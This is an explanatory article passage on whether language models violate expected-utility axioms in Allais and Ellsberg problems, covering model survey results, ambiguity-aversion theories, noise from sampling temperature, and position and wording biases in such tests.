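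This uniform caution is consistent with expected utility, but only for someone who cares very little about extra money. With Allais's amounts and the utility of nothing set to 0, someone who prefers an 11% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $5 million must get less than 1.1 times as much utility from $5 million as from $1 million. A model can therefore pass an independence test and still be more cautious than most people would want a financial adviser to be.

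Zhang and Ma gave the same survey to six other models. Their results table labels the options only by letter. The figures below follow the usual lettering, in which A is the sure amount and D is the riskier option in its pair. The last column is a + d − 1, where positive values are in the human direction and negative values are in the opposite direction.

| Who answered | Chose A | Chose D | Net Allais pattern (points) |
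|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 57% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 96% | 94% | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 59% | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 91% | 45% | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 100% | 85% | 85 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 94% | 2% | −4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 5% | −21 |

Four of the six models show a stronger Allais pattern than the people they were imitating. This is an exception to Zhang and Ma's general finding that digital twins show fewer human biases than real participants do. DeepSeek V4-Flash mostly took the safer option in both pairs, so a test based only on majority choices would miss its 36-point gap. Gemma-4-31B-it was nearly consistent and very cautious, like the GPT-4.1-mini twins. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, tended to take the safer option more often once the sure amount was gone, as GPT-3.5 had in 2023.

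How to interpret each model's row depends on which letter marks the safer option. If D were the safer option instead, DeepSeek V3-0324 would be almost consistent, and Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b would show very strong Allais patterns. On either reading, some models choose consistently and others violate independence by a wide margin, so the answer differs between models.

Like the simulated students in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the twins may reflect a model's predictions about people rather than its own preferences. Accurate prediction does not easily explain why the twins' rate exceeds the human rate. But if a model predicts that a typical person would choose A and then D, and gives that answer for nearly every profile, a modest majority among people becomes near-unanimity among the twins. The 90-point gap for DeepSeek V3-0324 could arise this way without any preference of the model's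 own.

### A test that anyone who likes money would pass

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models that were not assigned a human role on four axioms that together imply expected utility. Completeness requires a definite answer that does not change when the options swap places. Transitivity rules out preference cycles. In the continuity test, a model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble between a larger and a smaller amount, and it should switch only once as the chance of the larger amount rises. In the independence test, it compares two lotteries before and after each is mixed with the same third lottery, and its preference should stay the same. Models complied more when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without this reasoning often fail even basic requirements of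 rationality.

The independence result is weaker than it sounds. In the item that Tak and colleagues print as an example, they instruct the model to maximise its monetary gain and offer these options:

| Option | 67% chance | 33% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 |
| B | $20 | $10 |

Option A pays more than B in one case and the same in the other, so A dominates B. The unmixed choice is between $30 and $20. A model passes if it chooses A and the $30, and it has been told to prefer more money to less.

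The theory that Tversky and Kahneman built to explain the Allais pattern also predicts a pass. In cumulative prospect theory, the later form of prospect theory, a person replaces each probability p of reaching a payoff level with a decision weight w(p). The value of A minus the value of B is then

w(0.67) · (u($30) − u($20)),

which is positive for any weighting function that gives a 67% chance some weight and any utility function that rises with money. Someone who reliably makes the Allais choices would therefore score full marks on this item. Tak and colleagues needed a known ranking of the lotteries in order to build the mixtures, which is why they told the model what to want. But once the goal is to maximise money, the item measures whether a model can read a simple gamble and follow an instruction.

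Failures on such items may not reflect preferences either. In one reasoning trace published by Tak and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B is given a plain choice between $20 and $30, this time with no stated goal. It reasons at length that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" is probably the right answer, but then answers $30. If it had answered "Indifferent", it would have seemed indifferent to the extra $10, when the answer actually came from uncertainty about the question's purpose.

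Other experiments in the same paper are more informative about independence. Tak and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen-3-4B many choices between a sure amount and a gamble, without telling it what to aim for. When the model reasoned first, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, and the weighting function fitted to its choices was nearly linear. Linear weights produce no certainty effect, because lowering the chance of winning from 100% to 80% then reduces a gamble's value by the same proportion as lowering it from 25% to 20%.

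*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found similar behaviour in newer models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and at most 10% where it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, taking the gamble in 83.5% and 10.8% of those trials respectively. A model that followed expected value in the Allais problem would choose B, which is worth $1.39 million on average against A's $1 million, and then D, so it would obey independence. It would also choose the riskier option in both pairs of the common-ratio version.

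That prediction still needs checking, because gpt-oss-120b's twins mostly took the sure amount, which a model that maximised expected value would not do with Allais's figures. The human role, the very large stakes, or both may have caused this.

### An item that would separate the theories

A better test would use lotteries in which neither option dominates, and would not tell the model what to maximise. The common-ratio version can do this if the researcher varies the larger prize, X. In one series, the model chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $X, with X rising in steps from 3,000 to 10,000. In the other, it chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $X. For each series, the researcher records the X at which the model switches to the larger prize.

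Under expected utility, the model should switch at the same X in both series, because in both it prefers the larger prize exactly when 0.8u(X) is greater than u($3,000). That X depends on the model's utility function, and is $3,750 if utility is linear and higher if the model is more cautious. With the typical human parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, cumulative prospect theory predicts a switch at about $5,300 when one option is certain and about $3,400 when neither is. The opposite violation, reported for GPT-3.5, would be to switch at a lower X in the series with the certain amount than in the other series.

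| | Switch with a certain option | Switch with no certain option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Expected utility, cautious | Above $3,750 | The same amount |
| Cumulative prospect theory, typical parameters | About $5,300 | About $3,400 |

This design also catches violations that a single pair of questions misses. With X fixed at $4,000, a very cautious model chooses the safer option in both questions and passes, even if it distorts probabilities. Raising X until the model switches shows whether it switches at the same value in both series.

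The two series should be the same in every other respect, including who receives the money, because a model's attitude to risk can depend on the setting. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 moved towards the sure amount when gambles on its own behalf carried a consequence, such as a GPU cost. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no reliable shift in the same comparison. If only one series mentioned such a consequence, a model like Opus 5 could switch at different points in the two series while obeying independence within each setting.

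## Do models avoid unknown probabilities, as people do with Ellsberg's urns?

Allais's problems state the probability of every outcome, but people often have to choose without knowing the probabilities. A firm hiring its first employee in a new country, for example, has no reliable estimate of the chance that the hire will work out. Economists call a situation with known probabilities risk and one with unknown probabilities ambiguity. In Savage's theory, the difference does not affect choice, because a person who isn't given a probability uses a degree of belief instead. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg published choice problems in which many people treat risk and ambiguity differently.

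### The three-colour urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A person first chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

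As Pawitan and Lee describe, people tend to prefer bet I to II and bet IV to III. Exactly 30 balls win under bet I and exactly 60 under bet IV, while the number of winning balls is unknown under bets II and III.

The bets have the same structure as those on the horse race, with yellow in place of horse C, so under P2 anyone who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

The usual choices also fit no single probability for black. The probability of red is 1/3, so preferring I to II implies that

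p(black) < 1/3.

Preferring IV to III implies that

p(black) + p(yellow) > 1/3 + p(yellow),

and so p(black) > 1/3. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the conflict. Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility and likes money simply wants the better chance of $100. Savage had corrected his own choices in Allais's problem, but Ellsberg reported that Savage was among those who wanted to keep their urn choices after thinking them over.

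### The two-urn version

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes Ellsberg's other design, which has two urns of 100 balls. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in both. Yet many would rather bet on the 50–50 urn, whichever colour wins.

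Let q be the probability someone assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn when red wins, q must be below 1/2. If they also prefer it when black wins, 1 − q must be below 1/2, so q must also be above 1/2, which is impossible.

This pair of choices also violates P2, which is easier to see if we draw one ball from each urn and the prize is $20.

| Bet | Known red, unknown red | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Known black, unknown black |
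|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Red, unknown urn | $20 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Black, known urn | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 |

The two bets on red differ only in the middle columns, as do the two bets on black. In those columns, red from the known urn pays the same as black from the unknown urn, and red from the unknown urn pays the same as black from the known urn. Under P2, a person who prefers to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown urn must therefore prefer to bet on black from the unknown urn rather than the known urn.

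A survey of 39 experiments like Ellsberg's classed only slightly more than half of participants, on average, as ambiguity-averse, meaning that they avoid unknown probabilities (cited in Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*).

### Results from language models

GPT-4 failed on Ellsberg's problem in 2024, but *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reports that it passed once the researchers gave it high-level normative principles. Users seldom include such principles in their prompts.

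Bini and colleagues included the two-urn problem among their six preference questions. In a single prompt, each model chose an urn for a $20 prize on drawing red, and then an urn for a $20 prize on drawing black. Large models from four companies (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) chose the urn with the known mix of colours both times in all 100 runs, which makes them more uniform than people. This was the only one of the sixteen questions on which all four gave the usual human answer every time. The statistical comparisons of larger with smaller models, and of newer with older ones, pool all six preference questions, so they don't clearly show whether this tendency grows with size.

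In 2026 Tak and colleagues ran an urn test on open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In their printed example, one urn contains 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other contains 50 balls in an unspecified ratio of red to black. A bet on either urn pays $30 if the ball drawn is red. They varied the prize and the wording, and randomized the order of the two options. Most models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

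The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, which does not write out its reasoning first, mostly chose based on the order in which the options appeared. Because that order was random, it chose the known urn about as often as the unknown one, which made it look like an exception with no aversion to ambiguity.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Ellsberg-style urns, but it measures how closely their choices track expected utility and explicitly excludes tests for ambiguity aversion.

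### Two other reasons to choose the known urn

In the test by Tak and colleagues, both urns pay only on red. A model that always chooses the known urn is consistent with expected utility theory if it believes that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, although that belief would be odd because nothing in the prompt favours black. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a proof that no single choice can reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless the researcher assumes something more about the person's preferences. Here the researcher would have to assume that the model treats red and black alike. Experimenters can check this with people by asking whether they mind which colour they bet on, but a test that pays only on red does not include that check.

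Bini and colleagues avoid this problem by offering bets on both colours, but their question still allows a tie. A model that gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns values the two bets equally, and expected utility theory allows it to choose either. Both studies ask for one urn or the other, so an indifferent model has to break the tie. Choosing the urn with the stated odds is an easy way to do so, and easy to justify in the short explanation that Bini and colleagues also request.

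Tie-breaking could account for much of what Tak and colleagues found. Their Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely in other gambles when it reasoned first, but with a $30 prize and even odds, both urns are worth $15, so expected value gives it no reason to prefer either. They also turned off random sampling, so a very slight preference for the known urn can produce the same answer on every run. A choice rate near 100% shows that the preference is consistent, but doesn't measure how much the model would give up to avoid the unknown urn.

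Sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity in some experiments. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn somewhat more often when Tak and colleagues told it to act sad, but less often, especially for large prizes, when they added a signal for sadness to its internal activity. Both shifts are compatible with a real aversion to ambiguity, but also with tie-breaking, since a near-tie would be easy to shift in either direction.

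### Two checks that separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish these cases by repeating the choice with black as the winning colour, and again with a slightly larger prize on the unknown urn, such as $31 against $30.

| How the model chooses | Red wins, equal prizes | Black wins, equal prizes | $31 on the unknown urn, each colour in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids ambiguity, at a cost of more than $1 | Known | Known | Known for both |
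| Believes red is clearly less likely than black | Known | Unknown | Known for red, unknown for black |
| Sees a tie and favours the known urn | Known | Known | Unknown for both |
| Follows the order of the options | Half and half | Half and half | Half and half |

Only ambiguity aversion leads a model to choose the known urn for both colours when the unknown urn pays $31. If the utility of nothing is set to 0, those choices imply that

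0.5u($30) > q · u($31) and 0.5u($30) > (1 − q) · u($31).

Adding the two inequalities gives u($30) > u($31), which is false for anyone who prefers more money to less. So no belief about the urn or attitude to risk can explain the choices.

A model that takes the $31 might still have a slight aversion worth less than a dollar. The choice rate does not measure the strength of the aversion, but the experimenter can measure it by varying the extra payment and recording where the model switches. A model that values money linearly but judges each colour by a worst-case probability of 40% will switch to the unknown urn only when the prize there exceeds $37.50, because 0.4 × $37.50 equals the $15 that the known bet is worth.

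Kuzmics and colleagues combine both checks in one question. Their known urn contains 49 white and 51 red balls, and their unknown urn contains 100 balls that are each green or yellow. A person bets on white, green or yellow for the same $10 prize. At least one of green and yellow must have a probability of 50% or more, so white, at 49%, is never the best bet for someone who maximises expected utility. The person can choose either green or yellow, which avoids the one-colour problem, and using 49 white balls instead of 50 rules out a tie between all three bets. Researchers could put this question to a language model almost unchanged.

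The prompt should also state that someone filled the unknown urn before any bet was offered. Otherwise a model might respond as if the experimenter will fill the urn to lower the odds of whichever bet it chooses. Its choice would then affect its chance of winning, and the sure-thing principle would not apply under Pearl's restriction.

### Is it irrational to avoid ambiguity?

Even if a model passed these checks and proved to be ambiguity-averse, economists and philosophers would disagree about whether it had made a mistake. Many defenders of the usual choices argue that someone with no evidence about the black balls has no good reason to settle on one probability for them. In maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a decision maker keeps a whole set of probabilities, works out the lowest expected utility of each option across the set, and chooses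 the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, the value of an act f is

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where C is the set of probabilities that the decision maker considers possible.

Smooth ambiguity models, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, are less extreme. Here the decision maker gives a probability to each possible composition of the urn and calculates the option's expected utility under each one. A curved function φ then transforms these values before the decision maker averages them:

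V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(EU(f, p)),

where μ(p) is the probability given to composition p. The curve penalises an option whose prospects depend heavily on the composition, much as a curved utility function penalises a gamble. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to subjective expected utility.

Both theories reproduce the usual choices in the three-colour urn. Suppose the decision maker considers two compositions, one with no black balls and one with 60, and in the smooth model gives each a probability of one half. The utility of $100 is 1, the utility of nothing is 0, and φ is the square root function.

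| Bet | Expected utility, no black | Expected utility, 60 black | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| II | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| III | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.79 |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

In both value columns, I is higher than II and IV is higher than III. The ordinary average of the two expected utilities is the same for I and II, and for III and IV, so an expected-utility maximiser with these beliefs would be indifferent within each pair.

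*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* treats maxmin as a plausible alternative standard for good decisions, but cumulative prospect theory as a description of how people choose. A model that follows maxmin violates P2, but it could be deliberately applying a rule for cases with little evidence.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reject this defence in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), partly because ambiguity-averse agents can prefer to avoid free information. In the three-colour urn, for example, a maxmin agent that considers every number of black balls possible prefers IV to III. Now suppose someone offers to tell it, before it chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, III and IV both pay $100. If it is not, III pays on red and IV pays on black. Red then has a probability of at least 30/90, while black could have a probability of zero,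 so an agent that updates each composition separately chooses III. The agent would therefore rather not be told, because the information would lead it to choose the bet it considered worse at the start.

An agent that updates in this way also violates the sure-thing principle in its dominance form. It prefers III if the ball is not yellow and is indifferent if the ball is yellow, yet it prefers IV when it does not know whether the ball is yellow. Defenders can reply that the agent should commit to IV in advance or use another updating rule. Either way, the agent gives up the simple method that made Savage's businessman example appealing, which was to consider each case separately and then combine the answers.

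Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain the human choices as a habit that people misapply to a fair urn. The habit works well when other people can manipulate the odds. For example, it is often wise to refuse a stranger's bet if only the stranger knows the odds.

Pawitan and Lee also distinguish bets on one draw from bets on separate draws. If all four bets in the three-colour problem concern the same ball, I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever its colour, and so do II and III. A person who insists on the first pair therefore gains nothing over someone who holds the second. Pawitan and Lee argue that the sure-thing principle assumes a single draw, and that ambiguity aversion less obviously violates it when the draws are independent. This matters for language models because researchers often ask each question in a separate run, where the model has no information that the bets concern the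 same ball.

### People's choices do not fit the theories either

One argument for maxmin and similar theories is that they account for what people do. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this with a small change to their urn experiment. Before betting, each of 27 participants would see two draws from the unknown urn, with the first ball replaced before the second. Participants had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows.

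The most common plan, which 13 people chose, was to bet on the colour that came up twice, and on white if the draws were mixed. This plan gives a 49% chance of winning after mixed draws. A better plan is to bet on green after green then yellow, and on yellow after yellow then green. The two mixed orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains. If the share of green balls is g, the chance of winning after mixed draws is

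½g + ½(1 − g) = 50%.

The order of the draws works like a fair coin that picks the colour, which removes the ambiguity completely. The better plan wins more often for every composition in which mixed draws can occur, and equally often for the others.

The classical theories of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin and the smooth models, rule out choosing a plan that is worse in this way. Yet 18 of the 27 participants chose one (67%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 83%). The other nine chose plans that fit subjective expected utility.

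The participants may have found the task confusing, since it is harder than Ellsberg's. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that the same people seem to avoid ambiguity in the simpler problem. Of the 17 who would bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white with no draws. Only two of the nine whose plans fit expected utility said the same. The sample is small and the follow-up question was hypothetical, but the pattern suggests that many Ellsberg choices come from a general dislike of the unknown urn rather than a worst-case calculation.

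This weakens maxmin as a description of people but does not refute it as a standard. A maxmin agent that considers every composition possible would choose one of the plans that guarantee at least a 50% chance of winning. Only three participants did so, and by that standard the others made an avoidable mistake. The same experiment would be informative for a language model that still chose the known urn after the two checks. If the model bet on white after both mixed results, it would depart from the classical theories of ambiguity aversion as well as from expected utility.

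## How much of a measured violation is noise or wording?

A model that ranks every lottery by expected utility can appear to violate the independence axiom if its answers vary at random. For example, it could take the sure amount in 95 of 100 runs of one Allais problem and the safer option in only 68 of 100 runs of the paired problem. Changing the order of the options can produce a much larger gap between the two rates.

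### Random error in the common-ratio problem

Economists often describe random choice with a logistic rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (EU(A) − EU(B)))).

The sensitivity parameter α sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in expected utility. At α = 0 the chooser picks each option half the time, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the better one.

In the common-ratio problem, A is $3,000 for certain and B is an 80% chance of $4,000, while C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, then

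EU(A) − EU(B) = u($3,000) − 0.8u($4,000),

EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.25 · (u($3,000) − 0.8u($4,000)).

The second advantage is a quarter of the first, so random error has more influence on the second choice. If α times the first advantage is 3, the model takes A in 95% of runs. For the second choice, that product is 0.75, so the model takes C in only 68% of runs. If a researcher pairs independent runs of the two choices, about 31% of the pairs will show the Allais pattern (A and D) and about 3% the reverse (B and C), with no violation of expected utility.

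Noise can also produce the reverse pattern. A chooser who cares only about expected money prefers B, which is worth $3,200 on average, to the sure $3,000. If the safer option's scaled advantage is −3 in the first pair and −0.75 in the second, this chooser takes the safer option in 5% of runs in the first pair and 32% in the second.

In the common-consequence version, the logistic rule predicts the same rate of safer choices in both pairs, because with Allais's own amounts the safer option's advantage is 0.11u($1 million) − 0.10u($5 million) in each. Random errors still produce violations, but equally many in each direction, so they don't explain the 26-point gap among the American participants of Toubia and colleagues. People may make fewer errors when one option is a sure amount. If α were four times as high in the first pair as in the second, the rule would again predict rates of 95% and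 68%.

### Does the human effect survive?

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that ordinary choice data can't show whether people have preferences that violate independence, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about noise. They asked 900 people online for valuations instead. In one task, people named the sure amount they considered as good as, for example, an 80% chance of a prize. In the other, they named the amount that, at a 25% chance, was as good as a 20% chance of the same prize. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be equal apart from noise. They found no systematic difference in the direction of the common-ratio effect. The same people also made ordinary choices, which showed how noise can produce the effect in someone without the underlying preference.

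In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise can bias valuations too, especially when people are averse to risk. They recommend a stricter test of choices. Someone who follows expected utility should take A at least half the time if and only if they take C at least half the time. Logistic noise can pull a rate of 95% down towards 50%, but not past it. They applied this test to 143 earlier studies and found the common-ratio effect in 41% of them and its reverse in 7%. In the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appeared in only 10% of cases, partly because traditional experiments used a narrow range of prizes and probabilities in which the effect is easier to find.

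Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 results pass the stricter test. In their first pair, 80% of people took the sure amount. If everyone had the same preferences and logistic noise, 59% would have taken the safer option in the second pair, but only 35% did.

The majority test can wrongly indicate a violation when people in a group have different preferences. If 60% of a group have the scaled advantages of 3 and 0.75, and the other 40% almost always take the larger prize, then 57% of the group take A but only 41% take C, although everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility. The same can happen when a researcher pools a model's answers across many assigned identities or paraphrases, so it is safer to apply the test to each prompt separately.

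Even in people, the direction of the Allais pattern depends on the probabilities and prizes used. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested the common-ratio and common-consequence versions over a wide range of both, and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility explains. A Caltech summary of the project describes small common-ratio preferences in the usual direction, but systematic common-consequence preferences in the reverse direction. A model that shows a reverse pattern on unfamiliar figures may therefore be more like people than it seems.

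### Noise that comes from the sampler

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question whether the logistic rule is the right way to add noise to expected utility. They favour models in which the utility function varies between choices. In these models, someone might be more cautious at one moment than at another but obeys expected utility each time. The rates for A and C should then be equal even in the common-ratio problem, so any reliable gap is evidence against expected utility.

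The disputed process is unobserved in people but partly known in language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, shows that drawing a model's next piece of text at random is mathematically the same as adding independent noise to the model's internal score for each possible piece and picking the one with the highest total. The temperature setting determines the size of the noise. If the scores rise in proportion to expected utility, the model's choices follow the logistic rule.

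Buchanan and Foster studied models that chose between investment portfolios and answered with a single letter. After they corrected for the order of the options, a simple expected utility formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score differences of seven open-weight models. A model that closely follows this formula should show a common-ratio gap from sampling noise alone.

That gap depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the scaled advantages from 3 and 0.75 to 6 and 1.5, and the share of pairs with the Allais pattern falls from 31% to 18%. At a temperature of zero the pattern disappears, because the model always takes the safer option. If the model prefers A in one pair and D in the other, lowering the temperature makes the pattern more frequent. Running the same items at two temperatures is therefore an easy way to tell the two cases apart. This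 test is less reliable for reasoning models, because random variation enters at every step of the reasoning and not just in the final letter.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Instead of asking whether an agent violates expected utility, a researcher can estimate how closely its choices follow it. Jeff Helzner does this in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, using the logistic rule extended to any number of options:

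P(r) = exp(α · EU(r)) / Σ exp(α · EU(j)),

where the sum is over the options on offer. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. At α = 100, an option that is better than its only rival by 0.01 on this scale wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.05 wins 99%. Helzner estimates α together with the agent's beliefs and utilities, and calls it the agent's sensitivity.

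He tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using two tasks. In one, the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and zero, one or two investigators might agree that the claim deserved it. In the other, it chose between urn gambles paying $0 to $3. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports GPT-4o's urn task in detail. The task used 30 gambles. Eight stated the number of balls of every colour, twelve gave only limits for some colours, and ten gave the number for only one colour. The model first assessed each gamble in writing, then chose between two, three or four of them. It saw each of 100 problems three times at each of five temperatures, with the options shuffled.

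| Model | Task | Change in sensitivity per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insurance | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insurance | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Urns | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 77% |

As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity to expected utility on the urns fell from about 110 to about 52. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, this drop means that GPT-4o would choose the better one 74% of the time instead of 90%.

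The results for Claude are inconclusive. The insurance test could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The May 2026 report on the urn task concluded that the choice of model was the dominant factor, but Helzner's July paper calls the pattern only suggestive of a difference between models.

Helzner explains that the urn task does not test for ambiguity aversion, because the method infers the model's beliefs from its choices and allows those beliefs to be pessimistic. An agent that avoids unknown odds can therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser with high sensitivity and pessimistic beliefs about the ambiguous gambles. Any part of its behaviour that pessimistic beliefs cannot reproduce lowers the estimate of α and so looks like random error. Separating these explanations would require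 a model of choice with its own parameter for ambiguity, such as a version of maxmin expected utility, and a separate analysis of each of the three groups of gambles.

For the same reason, a low sensitivity would not show that an agent violates independence, because careless choices and systematic violations can both lower it. Helzner also warns against reading α as a general score for rationality, since it describes a whole procedure, including the written assessments and the software that converts them into numbers.

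### Position and labels

Random error makes a model's choices less predictable, but a bias toward one position in the list can make them look like firm preferences. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical portfolios, A and B. An unbiased chooser would pick each half the time. Nine of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave more than 95% of the probability, on average, to one of the two portfolios.

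This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it also affects choices between different ones. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, with the options swapped the second time. A model that chooses by content should switch letters, so they counted how often each model chose the same position both times.

| Pair of portfolios | Same place chosen both times |
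|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return and a higher risk | 14% |
| Both have equal utility, by the fitted formula | 42% |

In the last row, individual models ranged from 27% to 59%. The Allais problems resemble the second row, since neither option is clearly better. The Ellsberg problems can resemble the third row, because the two urns may be tied.

A fixed option order can therefore create an Allais pattern on its own. For Qwen 3 14B, listing an option first increased the model's preference for it about as much as adding two percentage points to its expected annual return. In the logistic rule, this added 1.38 to the first option's scaled advantage. If a model with this bias is otherwise indifferent between the safer and riskier options in both Allais pairs, it will choose whichever comes first 80% of the time. If the researcher lists the safer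 option first in one pair and second in the other, the model will choose it in 80% of runs for the one pair and 20% for the other. This 60-point gap crosses 50%, so the majority test would wrongly report a violation.

Presenting every pair in both orders solves the problem. Let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing the first place in the original order, and L₂ the log-odds of choosing it after the swap. The advantage of being first is part of both numbers, while the difference in utility changes sign, so

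½(L₁ − L₂)

leaves only the difference in utility. The researcher has to do this for each item, because the bias is not constant. Qwen 3 8B on average favoured the first option in one set of portfolio pairs and the second option in others.

When Buchanan and Foster told four small open-weight models to reason before choosing, the position effect grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the log-odds scale. The result may not hold for larger models or for models trained to reason.

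If option A always comes first, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates the two by asking models to pick one of four meaningless codes (ZK, MP, RV and QT) in changing orders, 50 times per model. One model version tended to favor a particular code, while another favored a particular position. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful change when they replaced A and B with random labels, but another model might behave differently. Shuffling labels and positions independently controls for both preferences.

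### Question order, phrasing and mood

The order of questions can matter as much as the order of options. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the interviewer asked about him first, and 57% did when the question followed one about Al Gore. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tested a small Qwen model for such effects using pairs of yes-or-no questions, with the first answer kept in the conversation. The model's answers were almost completely predictable for 17 of 18 pairs when it was asked for its own judgment, and for 7 of 8 when it was asked to answer as a survey respondent. Some answers still flipped completely when the question order was reversed, and the choice of answer labels changed several results.

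A model can give the same answer in 100 runs of one prompt and the opposite answer in 100 runs of another that should be equivalent. Repeating a single prompt measures sampling noise but not sensitivity to wording, and when a model answers this consistently, 100 runs provide little more information than one. Question order may also affect the answers when a study puts both halves of an Allais or Ellsberg problem in the same prompt, as Bini and colleagues did with the two urns.

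Rewording a question can change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios as ordinary sentences, as more neutral sentences, and as a compact list of figures. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion was 0.0091 with the ordinary sentences, 0.0058 with the neutral ones, and 0.0002 with the list, which is close to indifference to risk. Other models changed less. Under all three phrasings, every open-weight model still preferred the portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, so a model can read the figures correctly and still lack a stable attitude to risk.

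A model could be cautious when lotteries are described in sentences and bold when they are presented in a list, yet obey expected utility in each format. It would break a more basic assumption than independence, that a preference between two lotteries does not depend on how someone describes them. But if one Allais pair appears in sentences and the other in a list, the change of format will look like a violation of independence.

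Emotional prompts raise the same problem. Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen model to act sad before it chose an urn, so its choices may reflect how it portrays a sad person. To test independence under a given mood, researchers have to prompt the same mood for both pairs of lotteries. Otherwise, a difference in choices between the pairs may only reflect the change in mood.

### Consistent purchases do not imply independence

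A model's consistency score can depend on the wording of the task. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had a GPT model repeatedly divide a budget between two goods at different prices. They checked for conflicting purchases, such as buying bundle X when Y was cheaper and buying Y on another occasion when X was cheaper. These conflict because each purchase implies a preference for the more expensive bundle. GPT scored high on consistency, above a comparison group of people, but its score fell when Chen and colleagues expressed the prices differently.

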